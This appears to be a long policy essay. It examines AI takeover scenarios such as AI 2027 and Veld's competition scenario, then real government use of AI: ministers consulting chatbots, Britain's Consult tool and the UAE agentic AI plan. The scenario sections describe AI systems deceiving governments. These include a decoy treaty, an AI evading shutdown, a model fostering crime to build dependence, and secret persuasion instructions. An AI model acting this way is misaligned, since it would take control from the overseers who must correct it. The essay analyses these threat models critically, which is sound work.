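People still make some important choices in this ending. In February 2028 the President asks Safer-3, the latest model, for advice on China. It offers three strategies: doing nothing, racing to win outright, and making a deal. The President chooses to race. By June, however, some American negotiators wear earpieces to hear the AI's advice, and the AIs on both sides steer the talks. In July the Chinese AI secretly offers to betray its own government in exchange for a share of the resources in space. The American AI negotiates the bargain and reports it accurately to the White House, which approves it. China's leaders learn only about a public treaty that the two AIs wrote as a decoy.

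The committee also decides how much the AI may help candidates in the 2028 presidential election. It gives both major parties equal access, partly out of principle and partly because a member might go to the press if it didn't. The opposition candidate wants Congress to control the AI. The Vice President answers that Congress would be too slow, and wins easily in November.

Kokotajlo and colleagues describe this election as mostly fair, which is generous, because in May the public received a version of the AI with secret instructions to improve people's opinion of AI. That would help the administration that had built it, even if both candidates got equally good speeches. Voters also couldn't replace the executives who served on the committee with the President, only the President himself.

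Copies of the AI manage the economic transition and help approve medicines, but the committee can still tell them what to do. So in this ending a small group rules through AI, at least at first, and the state is not fully AI-run. An appendix to the scenario argues that this cannot last, because people will eventually realise how much power the committee has and demand it back. The committee would then have to surrender its power or end democracy.

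Kokotajlo and colleagues consider it plausible either that the committee shares power or that some of its members seize it. Members who wanted to share power could alert Congress, and while the committee was divided, neither side could use the AIs for itself alone. Ambitious members might instead remove their opponents, especially if they learned from the AI that a takeover was almost certain to succeed. Members who had committed crimes would have another reason to keep control, because other people's AI systems might uncover those crimes. The safeguard in this account is disagreement within the committee, and an election cannot guarantee that its members will disagree.

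### What the story assumes about the state

Kokotajlo and colleagues based their forecasts up to the end of 2026 largely on trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. They consider later events much harder to predict, and compare forecasting a superhuman AI's strategy to guessing the moves of a far better chess player. They also ran tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis. But trends in test scores are weak evidence of how courts, legislatures and ministries will behave, and the later events in the scenario depend on four assumptions about these institutions.

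In May 2027 of the scenario, the government requires everyone who works on OpenBrain's models to get a security clearance within two months, and most do. The scenario depicts this but doesn't argue for it. Slower vetting would barely change the plot, because AI is already doing most of the research and the company can manage with fewer people. The requirement matters more because it removes some of the people most likely to object, as OpenBrain sidelines or fires employees who sympathise with AI safety for fear that they might become whistleblowers.

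**Congress and the courts do not effectively intervene.** In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues say that both are too slow, too poorly informed, and too divided or deferential to the President, but they do little to support this in the scenario. They make a better case about the courts when the President closes the rival companies. They concede that this would be a legal nightmare if the companies' leaders resisted, so they have the leaders accept positions in the merged project instead of suing, and courts can rarely act when nobody brings a case.

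Congress's inaction is harder to explain. Legislators could plausibly remain ignorant while OpenBrain keeps its best models secret, and the summary of AI 2027 predicts that such secrecy will leave a small group to make the crucial decisions with little oversight. But the October leak ends much of the secrecy, and many legislators then say that stopping AI is their top priority. The scenario works only if Congress then achieves almost nothing for about two months, which is possible but far from certain. Legislators have also had some warning, since Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, according to AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario.

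**The scenario assumes AI advice so good that officials who refuse it lose out.** Some officials won't use Agent-5, and rivals who do outperform them. The scenario mostly just depicts this, though it does explain that a superintelligent adviser would be better and faster than any other. But good advice does not remove a stubborn official from office. The President can dismiss a Cabinet secretary at once, but federal judges serve for life, and a senator elected in November 2026 does not face the voters again until 2032, two years after nearly everyone dies in the scenario. The assumption therefore fits the executive branch well, but not Congress or the courts, which could stop the handover. Still, a few stubborn senators would achieve little unless they had enough votes to block something.

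Of their assumptions, Kokotajlo and colleagues argue most fully for the one that AI can persuade elites. In their scenario, Agent-5 lobbies, trades favours and plays office politics, and its audience already wants to believe that the project is safe. They deliberately avoid claiming that AI could talk anyone into anything, and they maintain that the story would make sense even if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist.

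That seems too modest. A typical lobbyist could not persuade the armed forces to give up human control within months of a front-page warning that the AI might be hostile. Lobbyists also compete with other lobbyists. Agent-5 has a much easier task, because senior officials who disagree can all turn to it for advice, and copies of it help monitor it. Its lack of a serious competitor in Washington contributes at least as much to its influence as its skill at persuasion.

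### When governments choose a dangerous AI

Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, published by the AI Futures Project in January 2026, tests what competition would change. It keeps the dates of *AI 2027* but gives OpenBrain two American rivals only a month behind. In the scenario, competition pushes all three companies to release powerful models early. One of these models removes a safety check from hospital software, and four patients die.

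The deaths make Congress far more active than in the original story. Congress requires companies to give the Department of Energy their most advanced models for security tests, and authorises $1.5 billion for safety research. Congress's helplessness in *AI 2027* therefore depends partly on the public seeing so little of the technology. One reader objected that four deaths would be in the news for a day and that voters rank AI among their least important concerns. If that is right, Congress might stay passive even without secrecy.

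American officials then have two rival AIs test each other, and order OpenBrain to shut down Agent-4, which they judge to be probably hostile. Agent-4 escapes and offers its services to dozens of other governments. It tells them that the United States wants to dominate the world, and that they will be able to watch everything Agent-4 does and switch it off at any time. Washington responds by threatening trade restrictions and offering a share in 15% of America's AI computing power to countries that let American inspectors into their large data centres. Its closest allies also get seats on the Oversight Committee, with votes on a few major decisions.

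More than a dozen countries, including Brazil, India and Russia, turn the offer down to avoid depending on the United States, but come to depend on Agent-4 instead. They start by giving it low-stakes tasks. Some then use it against crime, which falls sharply, although Agent-4 has also been helping criminal groups so that governments will need it more. As the threat of war grows, many put it in charge of aiming drones and missiles. This is a more believable route to an AI-run state than a sudden change of mind in Washington, because each step is small and taken for a reason the government could defend in public.

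The United States also relies heavily on AI advice, but its model, Elara-3, is honest. When Agent-4 and its Chinese ally secretly propose to divide the resources in space, Elara-3 tells the White House, which accepts the deal. The other governments hear only about a public arms-control treaty. Veld concludes that honest advice makes a government steadily better at pursuing its own interests, while hostile advice makes it steadily worse. So if two governments delegated about equally, one could still be governing and the other not. Their officials would have trouble telling which situation they were in, since both would believe they had an excellent adviser.

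Kokotajlo commented that the events seemed a little too fast and too optimistic, but that similar things happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises. The exercises are useful for finding possibilities that a single writer would miss, but they are weaker evidence of what a real cabinet would do, because the players know they are there to act out an AI crisis. Veld thinks much the same events could follow if superhuman AI arrived in 2030 or 2035, since the story depends more on how quickly AI improves once it can do its own research than on the year that begins.

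### A plan to hand over part of the state

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that it recommends to governments rather than predicts. In it, the United States and China agree to slow down, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the world was on track for a "really scary status quo", in which the same development would take about a year.

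Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan, explains how it works in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The two countries first locate an estimated 98.5% of the world's AI chips and put them in data centres that both can inspect. In the early 2030s they jointly raise the permitted level of AI, and in the mid-2030s they stop at about the level of the most brilliant people. They keep these systems under heavy guard and use them to work out how to make more powerful ones safe. AI forecasters also help voters and politicians judge which policies would work.

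Around 2040, once researchers are very certain that the AIs are safe, governments give them what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of the state. People keep the "policy layer", so a president would still make the day-to-day decisions, including how strict to make the test for disability benefits. But an AI would control the nuclear missiles, and would refuse to fire them for someone attempting a coup. The plan therefore gives AI the final say over the gravest decisions, whereas a cautious agency would start by handing over ordinary ones.

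The plan is designed to make the machines refuse some orders, and there is a good argument for that. An automated army would have no soldiers who could refuse an order, as KGB officers did in Moscow in 1991. Civilians would have little leverage either. By the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans have paid work, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Everyone else lives on a "citizen's dividend", which rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. People would be extremely rich, but the state would hardly need them, so they would have to rely on AI to stop a ruler from taking advantage of that.

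The boundary between the two layers is a problem. If a president sent troops into a city after a disputed election, supporters would call it keeping order and opponents would call it a coup. An AI with the power to stop coups would have to decide which side was right, and might in effect choose the winner of the election. The handover would also have to be hard to reverse, because an AI that returned the missiles to any president who asked would offer no protection against one who wanted to misuse them.

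The AI's share of government decisions might also grow. In the *AI 2040* discussion on the Alignment Forum, a reader asked how the plan would settle hard philosophical questions, such as what counts as torture when people write laws for space. One of the plan's authors replied that by then "in practice we should mostly be handing off to the AIs", but conceded that making AIs good enough at philosophy for this may be very difficult. What counts as torture is a moral question with legal consequences, and most people would expect a legislature to settle it.

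*Plan A* gives little evidence of whether governments would behave this way, because its American leaders make only wise choices. Alexander says this was deliberate, and that the plan lets other countries act in their own interests. A reader of the group's announcement doubted that politicians would accept its view of superintelligence by 2028. The reader thought they were more likely to take over the AI companies, because that would be simpler and more popular. A takeover could leave the country with something like the Oversight Committee, whose members would then have to be willing to give up their power.

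### Two ways for a state to fail

Bullock, Hammond and Krier's *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025) has no plot or dates, but it covers a danger that *AI 2027* mostly leaves out. It builds on *The Narrow Corridor*, in which the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that people stay free only in a corridor where the state and society are both strong and keep each other in check. They call a state that is too strong a "despotic Leviathan" and one too weak to govern an "absent Leviathan". *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) gives the book's examples: China is despotic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo has an absent state, and Britain and the United States are inside the corridor.

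Bullock, Hammond and Krier argue that AGI could push a free country out of the corridor in either direction. A government could use it to watch and control people far more closely. The benefits agency, for example, might read claimants' messages and stop paying those who organise protests. Alternatively, companies and other groups could gain so much capability from AGI that the state could no longer govern them and would lose its legitimacy. Fraudsters, for instance, might use AI to file millions of false claims, until the agency could no longer pay anyone reliably and people turned to private companies for protection.

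The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* could easily become the despotic case if the committee kept its power. The race ending fits neither case. Its state is immensely capable, but neither officials nor the public control it. An AI controls both state and society, which a theory about the balance between them doesn't obviously account for. The absent state hardly appears in *AI 2027*, where the government stays close to OpenBrain and commands ever more powerful weapons. Veld's scenario comes closer, since criminals and terrorists can use the same AI as governments. But the governments fear an absent state and respond by delegating more to AI, which helps create an AI-run state.

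Bullock, Hammond and Krier recommend technical safeguards, institutions that combine AI with meaningful human oversight, and rules that adapt as the technology changes. They do not suggest keeping AI out of government. An agency that refused to use AI would avoid one route to despotism, but it would still have to deal with companies, claimants and fraudsters who used it.

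## Ministers and civil servants who use chatbots for advice and consultations

Some politicians already ask AI systems for advice, which is the first step officials take in the scenarios. The real cases so far are at the lower levels of delegation, where AI informs, drafts or at most recommends. It is often hard to tell whether the answers changed anything.

### Leaders who ask for a second opinion

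Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens Industri* in August 2025 that he used AI tools quite often, if only for a second opinion. *AI in government?* (Danh 2025) quotes examples of his questions: "What have others done? And should we think the complete opposite?" Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, objected that Swedes "didn't vote for ChatGPT". Her objection would be stronger if Kristersson had let the chatbot choose a policy. Someone who asks for the opposite view presumably has a view already, and may hear an argument that his staff were reluctant to make.

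In March 2025, *New Scientist* used freedom of information law to obtain the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what terms such as "quantum" and "antimatter" meant. A minister would once have put most of these questions to a junior official or a press officer. His department said the chatbot did not replace officials' advice. The records can't confirm that, because they contain his questions and the answers but not what he did next. Anyone could check whether he later appeared on the podcasts it suggested, but the effect of its answer about small businesses would be much harder to trace, since he must have read a good deal else on the subject.

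A more serious case came to light in October 2026. Cortellessa reported in *TIME* (*What Trump Has Built*, 2026) that President Trump had spent hours in the Oval Office in December 2025 questioning Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, with Musk present. Trump asked how Venezuelans would react if American forces captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok reportedly replied that Maduro was deeply unpopular and that many people would celebrate. American forces seized Maduro in January 2026. The account comes from an unnamed official who was there, according to Bot Mutiny's *Trump Quizzed Grok on Maduro Capture Reaction, TIME Reports* (2026).

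As The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) points out, no evidence has emerged that Grok's answer determined the operation. Trump was already ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats when he asked. The answer might still have reassured him if he was hesitating, but outsiders can't know. What happened afterwards may matter more, because people celebrated in the streets and officials told *TIME* that Trump concluded Grok was "ingenious". But Maduro's unpopularity was common knowledge, so this was an easy prediction and a poor reason to trust the chatbot on a harder question.

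Staff and legislators also use chatbots for their writing. In November 2026 a train passenger photographed an aide to Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, apparently consulting ChatGPT about a speech. Downing Street said the aide had wanted comments on a finished draft and that Burnham's speech included none of the suggestions, according to EconoTimes' *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft*. In Sweden, researchers at Chalmers University of Technology found AI-written text in about 300 of the motions that members of parliament submitted in a year, almost one in ten. None of the members had disclosed it, according to Delaryd's *Allt fler motioner skrivs med AI* (2026). The headline of Euronews' report on the research, *Politicians are letting AI write speeches and laws without telling voters* (2026), overstates the Swedish findings, because a motion is only a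 proposal and parliament votes most of them down. A member may also have decided what to propose before asking a chatbot to write it up.

### When an answer leads to action

Establishing whether a chatbot influenced a politician requires knowing what the politician intended beforehand and whether other advisers were saying the same thing. Both facts are not available together for any of these cases. The clearest example of influence does not involve a politician. In 2026 the American military received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Forces were preparing to intercept the ship when officials discovered that the report's author had relied on a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) cited the incident, which CNN had reported, in a letter to Trump on 28 October.

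The commanders had received what looked like an ordinary intelligence report and had not asked a chatbot anything. A minister might similarly receive a briefing without knowing that software had chosen its contents. Asking leaders whether they use ChatGPT would miss this kind of influence. But the officials did catch the mistake before anyone boarded the ship, so human checking still worked, though only just in time.

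Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, who signed the letter, argue that when the president or his staff consult a chatbot on official business, federal law requires the White House to keep both the questions and the answers. The Korea Times reports that an official told *Politico* the administration keeps every record the law requires. Dated records would at least show whether a question came before or after a decision, but they can be difficult to retrieve. Kyle's department refused one request for his full ChatGPT data because separating official material from the rest would have cost too much, though it said it could provide the questions and answers as plain text.

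Governments have also set different rules for their staff. Irish departments let civil servants use certain AI tools but forbid using them to generate answers to members of parliament or journalists, according to *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs* (Hosford, 2026). Britain's AI minister ordered changes to guidance that had urged civil servants to limit their use of AI, according to *AI minister updates guidance after 'don’t thank ChatGPT' advice to civil servants* (Koopman, 2026). The Irish rule protects the occasions when officials have to account for their actions, but an official could easily follow it to the letter and still rely on AI by writing the answer herself from an AI summary of the file.

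### How Consult sorts what the public sends in

AI is used more regularly in policymaking to analyse public consultations than to answer ministers' occasional questions. The British government runs about 600 consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Its Incubator for AI, a team that builds software for the civil service, developed a tool called Consult that analyses the responses in four steps.

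1. Consult goes through all the available responses to a question and produces a long list of themes, which it condenses into a shorter one.
2. Officials edit the list. They can merge themes, split them, rename them or add new ones.
3. A language model assigns each response to one or more of the themes.
4. People check some or all of the assignments and correct them by ticking and unticking boxes. A dashboard then shows how common each theme is and lets officials open the original responses.

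The second step gives officials the most influence over the result, because it determines what counts as a separate point. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) describes this step in the first live trial, a Scottish Government consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Consult had put every legally protected characteristic, such as age and disability, into a single theme. The officials split it up because they knew they would have to make decisions about each characteristic. They found the editing exhausting, and it didn't get easier with practice. At first they saw only three example responses for each theme. They thought this was too few to judge a theme by, so the team raised the number to ten.

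By the end, these officials thought they should have trusted the AI's themes more and changed them less, and they advised other departments to do the same. They had some reason to, because when checking responses they had often marked a point as missing from the list of themes, then found it in Consult's original long list. They also wanted to stop checking every response, though they weren't ready to drop human checks altogether. The deference experiments tested people on machine advice that was new to them, whereas these officials' trust grew with experience, partly for good reasons. It grew most for the step in which their own judgement mattered most.

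### What the agreement scores measure

Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes a much larger test, on a Department for Work and Pensions consultation about reforming disability benefits. Its 125 reviewers checked 87,738 answers. Both evaluations measure agreement with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. If *p* is the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer accepts, and *r* is the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult found, then

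F1 = 2*pr* / (*p* + *r*)

Suppose Consult assigns a response to "cost" and "delays", and the reviewer keeps both but adds "medical evidence". Then *p* is 1, *r* is two-thirds, and the score is 0.8. The evaluators averaged these scores over all the responses.

| | Scottish cosmetic procedures | Disability benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 6 | 17 |
| Reviewers who checked assignments | 6 | 125 |
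| Assignments left unchanged | 60% | 73% |
| Average F1, Consult and a reviewer | 0.76 | 0.816 |
| Average F1, two reviewers | 0.81 (from an earlier consultation) | 0.710 |
| Median time to check a response | 23 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Responses with a point outside the list | 14% | 4.5% |

In the disability test, reviewers agreed with Consult more than they agreed with one another, and Incubator for AI concludes that the tool is at least as good as people at this work. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because reviewers saw Consult's answer and decided whether to change it. If two reviewers each leave 73% of the answers alone, for unrelated reasons, both will leave the same answer alone only 53% of the time. They will therefore usually match Consult more often than they match each other, regardless of how good Consult is. Officials also gave more feedback on the themes between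 the two-reviewer comparison and the main check, which may have helped Consult's score.

Two reviewers also checked a separate batch of responses, which came through a campaign website. Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against them, slightly below the reviewers' score of 0.48 against each other. In a second round, with one reviewer per response, Consult scored 0.86. The Incubator for AI found these results encouraging, but the jump suggests that the score depends heavily on how people check the responses, or on changes to the themes, and not only on the software.

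A better test would have people assign themes without seeing the AI's answer. The Department for Transport tested the tool it built with the Alan Turing Institute both this way and with reviewers who could see the AI's analysis first. Comparing the results helps to show how far reviewers go along with the AI.

The disability evaluation found that Consult did about equally well on responses from people with and without a disability, and reviewers found missing points in the two groups' responses at almost the same rate. The median check took 19 seconds, but many responses were only a sentence or two and reviewers spent longer on the long ones, so the short median doesn't mean that they were careless.

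The software itself costs very little. The incubator's page *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* says this analysis now costs £20 million a year for about 500 consultations, or £40,000 each, and that early tests suggested Consult would be 400 times cheaper. That would be £100 per consultation, but this can't include much human checking. At 19 seconds each, the 70,738 disability responses that one reviewer checked would take 373 hours, and the real total must have been higher because more than a fifth of the checks took over a minute.

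Consult helped officials identify the main themes faster in a consultation on digital inclusion with 800 responses, but they still had to read every response to write the full report, according to Incubator for AI. Reading every response is feasible with 800 but not with 100,000, and the government announced in 2025 that it would soon use Consult on major consultations without officials checking each response. Consult will therefore save the most time on consultations where officials read the smallest share of the responses.

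### How a high score can hide a rare objection

Suppose the benefits agency consults on a stricter medical test and receives 10,000 responses, most of them about cost, delays or fairness. Forty respondents, some of them occupational therapists, point out that the test checks whether a claimant can sit for six hours and whether he can stand for six hours, but not whether he has to keep switching between the two, so the agency would refuse people like the warehouse worker with the back injury. No official or commenter had noticed this before, and if the forty are right, the regulation needs rewriting.

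Suppose the list has no theme for this point, so Consult files the forty responses under "fairness". The reviewers would have given them a new theme, so each of the forty scores 0. The other 9,960 responses score 0.82 on average.

- With the objection lost, the average score is (9,960 × 0.82 + 40 × 0) / 10,000 = 0.817.
- If Consult had handled all forty perfectly, it would be (9,960 × 0.82 + 40 × 1) / 10,000 = 0.821.

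Missing the most important point in the consultation lowers the score by 0.004, which nobody would notice. Checking a sample may not reveal the omission either. If officials check 200 responses at random, there is about a 45% chance that they see none of the forty that make the point. They would need to check about 720 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and might then dismiss it as an oddity.

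The real evaluations could also miss rare objections. When the Incubator for AI tested whether Consult's mistakes changed the order of the themes, it left out every theme that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses to a question, because small changes in rare themes would have moved them a long way in the ranking. That is reasonable for a ranking, but it would have excluded an objection raised in 0.4% of responses. Reviewers marked 4.5% of answers, about 3,200, as raising a point outside the list of themes. The evaluators took this as evidence that they had missed no common theme, but they could still have missed rare ones. Consult could not mark answers this way. It had a similar option in the Scottish trial but used it only 47 times, while the reviewers used it 793 times.

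Officials who work by hand can lose the forty responses too. They often draw up their themes from a sample, so they may leave out a rare objection, whereas Consult starts from all the responses. A tired reader on her three-hundredth response might also file the objection under "fairness", but she has at least read it and could mention it to a colleague. An official who sees only the dashboard can't do that unless she opens the right responses.

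The agency could reduce the problem with little extra work by having the software list every distinct objection, however rare, with the original text beside it. That would suit a consultation better than a ranking does, because a consultation is more useful for finding out what officials have overlooked than for measuring public opinion. People who respond are not a random sample of the public, so the number who make a point is weak evidence of how many people agree with it.

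### Responses that AI wrote

People can use AI-written submissions to exploit the same reliance on counting. Suppose a group that thinks the present test is too generous uses AI to send the agency 5,000 extra responses, each in different words. If 1,000 of the original 10,000 responses took that view, its share rises from 10% to 40%, while the occupational therapists' objection falls from 0.4% to less than 0.3%. Consult could put all 5,000 under the right theme and keep a high agreement score, but the ranking would still be badly misleading.

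This differs from the flood of fabricated comments on American internet rules in 2017, many of which reused the same text. Software can remove form letters by looking for repeated wording, but AI can word every copy differently. The Incubator for AI assessed Consult separately on the responses from the campaign website, which had its own questions, such as how losing a benefit would affect the respondent's life. Officials can separate responses this way when they recognise the campaign's website, but not when the responses arrive one by one through the government's own form. Checking identities would stop much of the fraud, but it could frighten off claimants who worry that criticising the agency will affect their payments.

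Many people also have good reasons to use a chatbot for this. A claimant who finds writing difficult might use one to explain her situation clearly, and her response would be as genuine as anyone else's. So officials shouldn't discard a response just because AI wrote it, even if they could tell.

Judging arguments by their content instead of counting them would help with both problems. The 5,000 responses and the forty would then each add one argument to the list. But someone could still have AI invent thousands of different technical objections, most of them wrong, and officials would need experts or more AI to sort through them. If they used AI, the software would decide which objections deserved a person's attention, a bigger role than counting themes.

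### Trials of chatbots in the civil service

Civil servants use chatbots mostly for summaries and drafts. Redbox, a government tool, helped more than 5,000 British officials summarise documents and draft briefings before development stopped, according to Think Digital Partners (2025). Some people fear that this kind of use will lead ministers to depend on AI briefings. Trials of such tools have mainly measured how much time they save.

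The largest British trial gave Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office software, to 20,000 civil servants from October to December 2024. The Government Digital Service reported that users estimated they saved an average of 26 minutes a day, nearly two weeks over a year, and that 82% would not want to go back to working without it.

The Department for Business and Trade got a less favourable result with the same product in the same months. It gave out 1,000 licences, surveyed users, and compared people doing set tasks with and without Copilot. People with Copilot summarised reports faster and better. They produced slides about seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse, and they were slower and less accurate at analysing data in a spreadsheet. The evaluators found no firm evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive. The two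 results are compatible, because people may well feel that they save 26 minutes a day even if they spend some of that time fixing the slides.

Both trials used models from late 2024, which were far weaker than today's, so the spreadsheet results are probably a poor guide to current tools. The problem with relying on users' estimates remains.

Studies of the quality of policy advice are harder to find. In one comparison that the British government published in 2025, two researchers reviewed the evidence on the same policy question, one with AI tools and one without. The review with AI took about a quarter less time and reached similar conclusions, though its first draft needed more revision. Because only one person worked each way, the difference could easily be due to the researchers rather than the tools. The Colorado trial, in which AI did not improve officials' work, had a stronger design,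 but those officials were deciding individual claims, not advising a minister.

None of these British studies measured whether using AI changed a decision. The Consult evaluators came closest. They used the ranking of themes as a proxy for what officials would conclude, and found that themes moved by only about half a place on average in the disability consultation. A direct test would not be difficult. One team could write recommendations using Consult and another by reading the same responses, and a panel could compare the results without knowing which was which. To test chatbots, officials could write down their view before and after consulting one, and a control group could do the same before and after rereading the file.

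AI analysis seems to have had little to do with the main decision on the disability reforms. On 1 July 2025, the day after the consultation closed, ministers removed the planned tightening of the main disability benefit from their bill because Labour members of parliament were threatening to vote the bill down. But few consultations attract that much political attention. On a subject like the licensing of cosmetic injections, most legislators will never look at the responses, and the officials' summary may be almost all a minister learns about what the public said.

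## Government decisions that AI systems already make or carry out

Computers have decided some official cases alone for decades. Tax office software can calculate a bill and send it without anyone looking at the file, which is the highest level of delegation. But most of this software only applies rules that people wrote. The systems in the scenarios work out for themselves how to handle a case, and governments have only begun to let such systems act.

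### Fixed rules and systems that learn

If a benefits agency refuses anyone who earns more than 1,000 a month, a programmer can write that rule in one line of code. The software will treat people with the same earnings the same way, and anyone who reads the line can see why it refused a claim. Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has let software like this issue official decisions on its own, but only if another law permits it and the decision involves no discretion or judgement.

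Fixed rules can still do a lot of harm. Australia's Robodebt scheme took people's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. A woman who earned $26,000 in the first half of the year and then lost her job would seem to have earned $1,000 a fortnight while she was on benefits, and the government would demand money back. But lawyers could read the faulty rule and challenge it, and in 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful.

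A learning system finds its own patterns in past cases. A language model can also read two hundred pages of medical notes and judge whether someone can sit for six hours, though nobody has written a rule for doing so. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a learning system that the Dutch tax authority used in the childcare benefits affair. The system scored applications for risk, and officials received the highest-scoring ones without an explanation. The officials made the decisions, but they had no rule to read, so they could not easily see what was wrong with the system.

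The scenarios depend on systems that learn or reason, because a government that automates decisions with fixed rules still needs people. Someone has to write the rules, update them when the law changes, and handle claimants the rules don't fit, such as a man who has to keep switching between sitting and standing. A country could automate every tax bill with fixed rules and still need officials who understand tax.

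*Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) describes agentic AI as several AI agents that divide up a task and pursue a complex objective over a long period, within limits that a person sets. If a benefits agency told such a system to settle every claim within 30 days, the system might choose which hospital to press for records and when to stop waiting for them, and either choice could lead to a claimant losing his benefit.

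### The plan in the United Arab Emirates

The official plan closest to the scenarios comes from the United Arab Emirates. On 23 April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations would move to agentic AI within two years. He said AI could already run a series of actions "without human intervention", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. He also wrote on X that AI "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time", as The National reported in *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI*.

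The government's reasons are mostly cost, speed and better service, but rivalry with other governments also plays a part. Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat* (2026) reports that in May the minister for AI, Omar Al Olama, told a retreat of more than 400 ministers and officials that early adopters would lead international rankings of governments and that the rest risked a widening gap. This rivalry is far milder than the military competition Kulveit and colleagues have in mind. If rankings are enough to make a government want to delegate this much, the handover in the scenarios may not require an arms race.

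The official wording has become more cautious since April. Sheikh Mohammed first spoke of "autonomous execution and decision-making". On 12 May the government still wanted models capable of "making decisions independently", according to Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* (2026). But the strategy the Cabinet approved on 25 November aims for models "supported by Agentic AI" across half of operations, services and procedures, according to Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge*. A ministry could meet that target with agents that only draft letters, while officials still make every decision. The change may just be loose drafting, since officials have used several versions of the phrase.

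### What is running

The systems the government has launched so far are modest compared with the plan. The table pairs the official description of each system with a level of delegation, which is inferred because the government has not published how much each system may do on its own.

| System | Status in early December 2026 | Official description | Likely level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service agent | Launched in May | Finds information for service staff | Informs |
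| Procurement agent | Launched in May | Supports purchasing teams and speeds up their work | Drafts or recommends |
| Tax audit agent | Launched in May | Improves data checks and tax reviews | Recommends |
| Technical support agent | Launched in May | Manages IT services and helps technical teams | May decide alone on routine faults |
| Cabinet AI Advisor | Launched around the start of September | Assesses policies and laws for ministers | Recommends |
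| Mira, an assistant for the public | Due from March 2027 | Takes requests in the user's own words | Unclear |

The agent most likely to act alone looks after the government's own computers. The tax agent could do more damage, because a business it wrongly flags may face an audit or a penalty. Presumably an auditor decides whether that happens, though this isn't clear from the official description.

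On 18 May the Cabinet had also approved a first list of services to convert, grouped into those for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public. At the same meeting it approved training for 80,000 federal employees, from ministers to new recruits, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. In June the government gave 50 federal bodies 90 days each to choose a service or operation, design an agent for it, and plan how to introduce it, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE launches 90-day agentic AI sprint across 50 federal entities*. The newsletter calls this a full launch, but the last of the three phases ends with "initial execution plans", so a body could apparently finish on time without a working agent.

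Officials had to favour work with many transactions, many users, clear written procedures and up-to-date data. An agency looking for savings would choose the same kind of work first. But clear procedures and up-to-date data also make work easy to automate with fixed rules, so some of the new agents may be doing what ordinary software could have done.

In late November the UAE government launched FedAI, a shared platform on which ministries can build and run agents, and two days later it announced 17 partners for the platform. *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026) lists Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud among them. Reports of the two announcements give many targets but not the number of agents in operation. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at the company Reem Finance, told Computer Weekly that the target was ambitious but credible because the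 country's digital services were already widely used. He thought the main obstacles were fragmented older systems and uneven data, which a better AI model would not fix by itself.

### What "50%" counts

The target could mean very different things depending on what the government counts. Suppose a ministry handles 100,000 cases a year through ten services, one with 91,000 cases and nine with 1,000 each. It could convert half its services by converting five small ones, which handle 5% of its cases, or the large one and four small ones, which handle 95%. In either case the agents might decide everything or nothing, because a service counts as converted however much is delegated to them.

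The preference for busy services suggests that the real programme will end up nearer 95% than 5%. But in each federal body, a team headed by the minister or director sets that body's targets and indicators under the framework approved in May. The Ministry of Cabinet Affairs and the Presidential Court have each chosen a target of 75%, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE government bodies target 75% AI agent deployment*. Unless an outsider checks the counting, the ministries' figures may not be comparable, and a ministry under pressure has a strong incentive to count generously.

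Other targets in the November strategy have the same problem. The government wants to improve the quality and accuracy of its outputs by 90%, but an office that already gets nine decisions in ten right cannot become 90% more accurate. Perhaps the aim is to cut mistakes by 90%, from ten in a hundred to one, but for that the government would need to know how many mistakes it makes now.

To compare the programme with the scenarios, an outsider would need to know how many decisions the agents make each year, how many of those a person approves first, and how often that person disagrees with the agent. A government that runs its agents through one platform could collect all three figures fairly easily.

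### Who can overrule an agent

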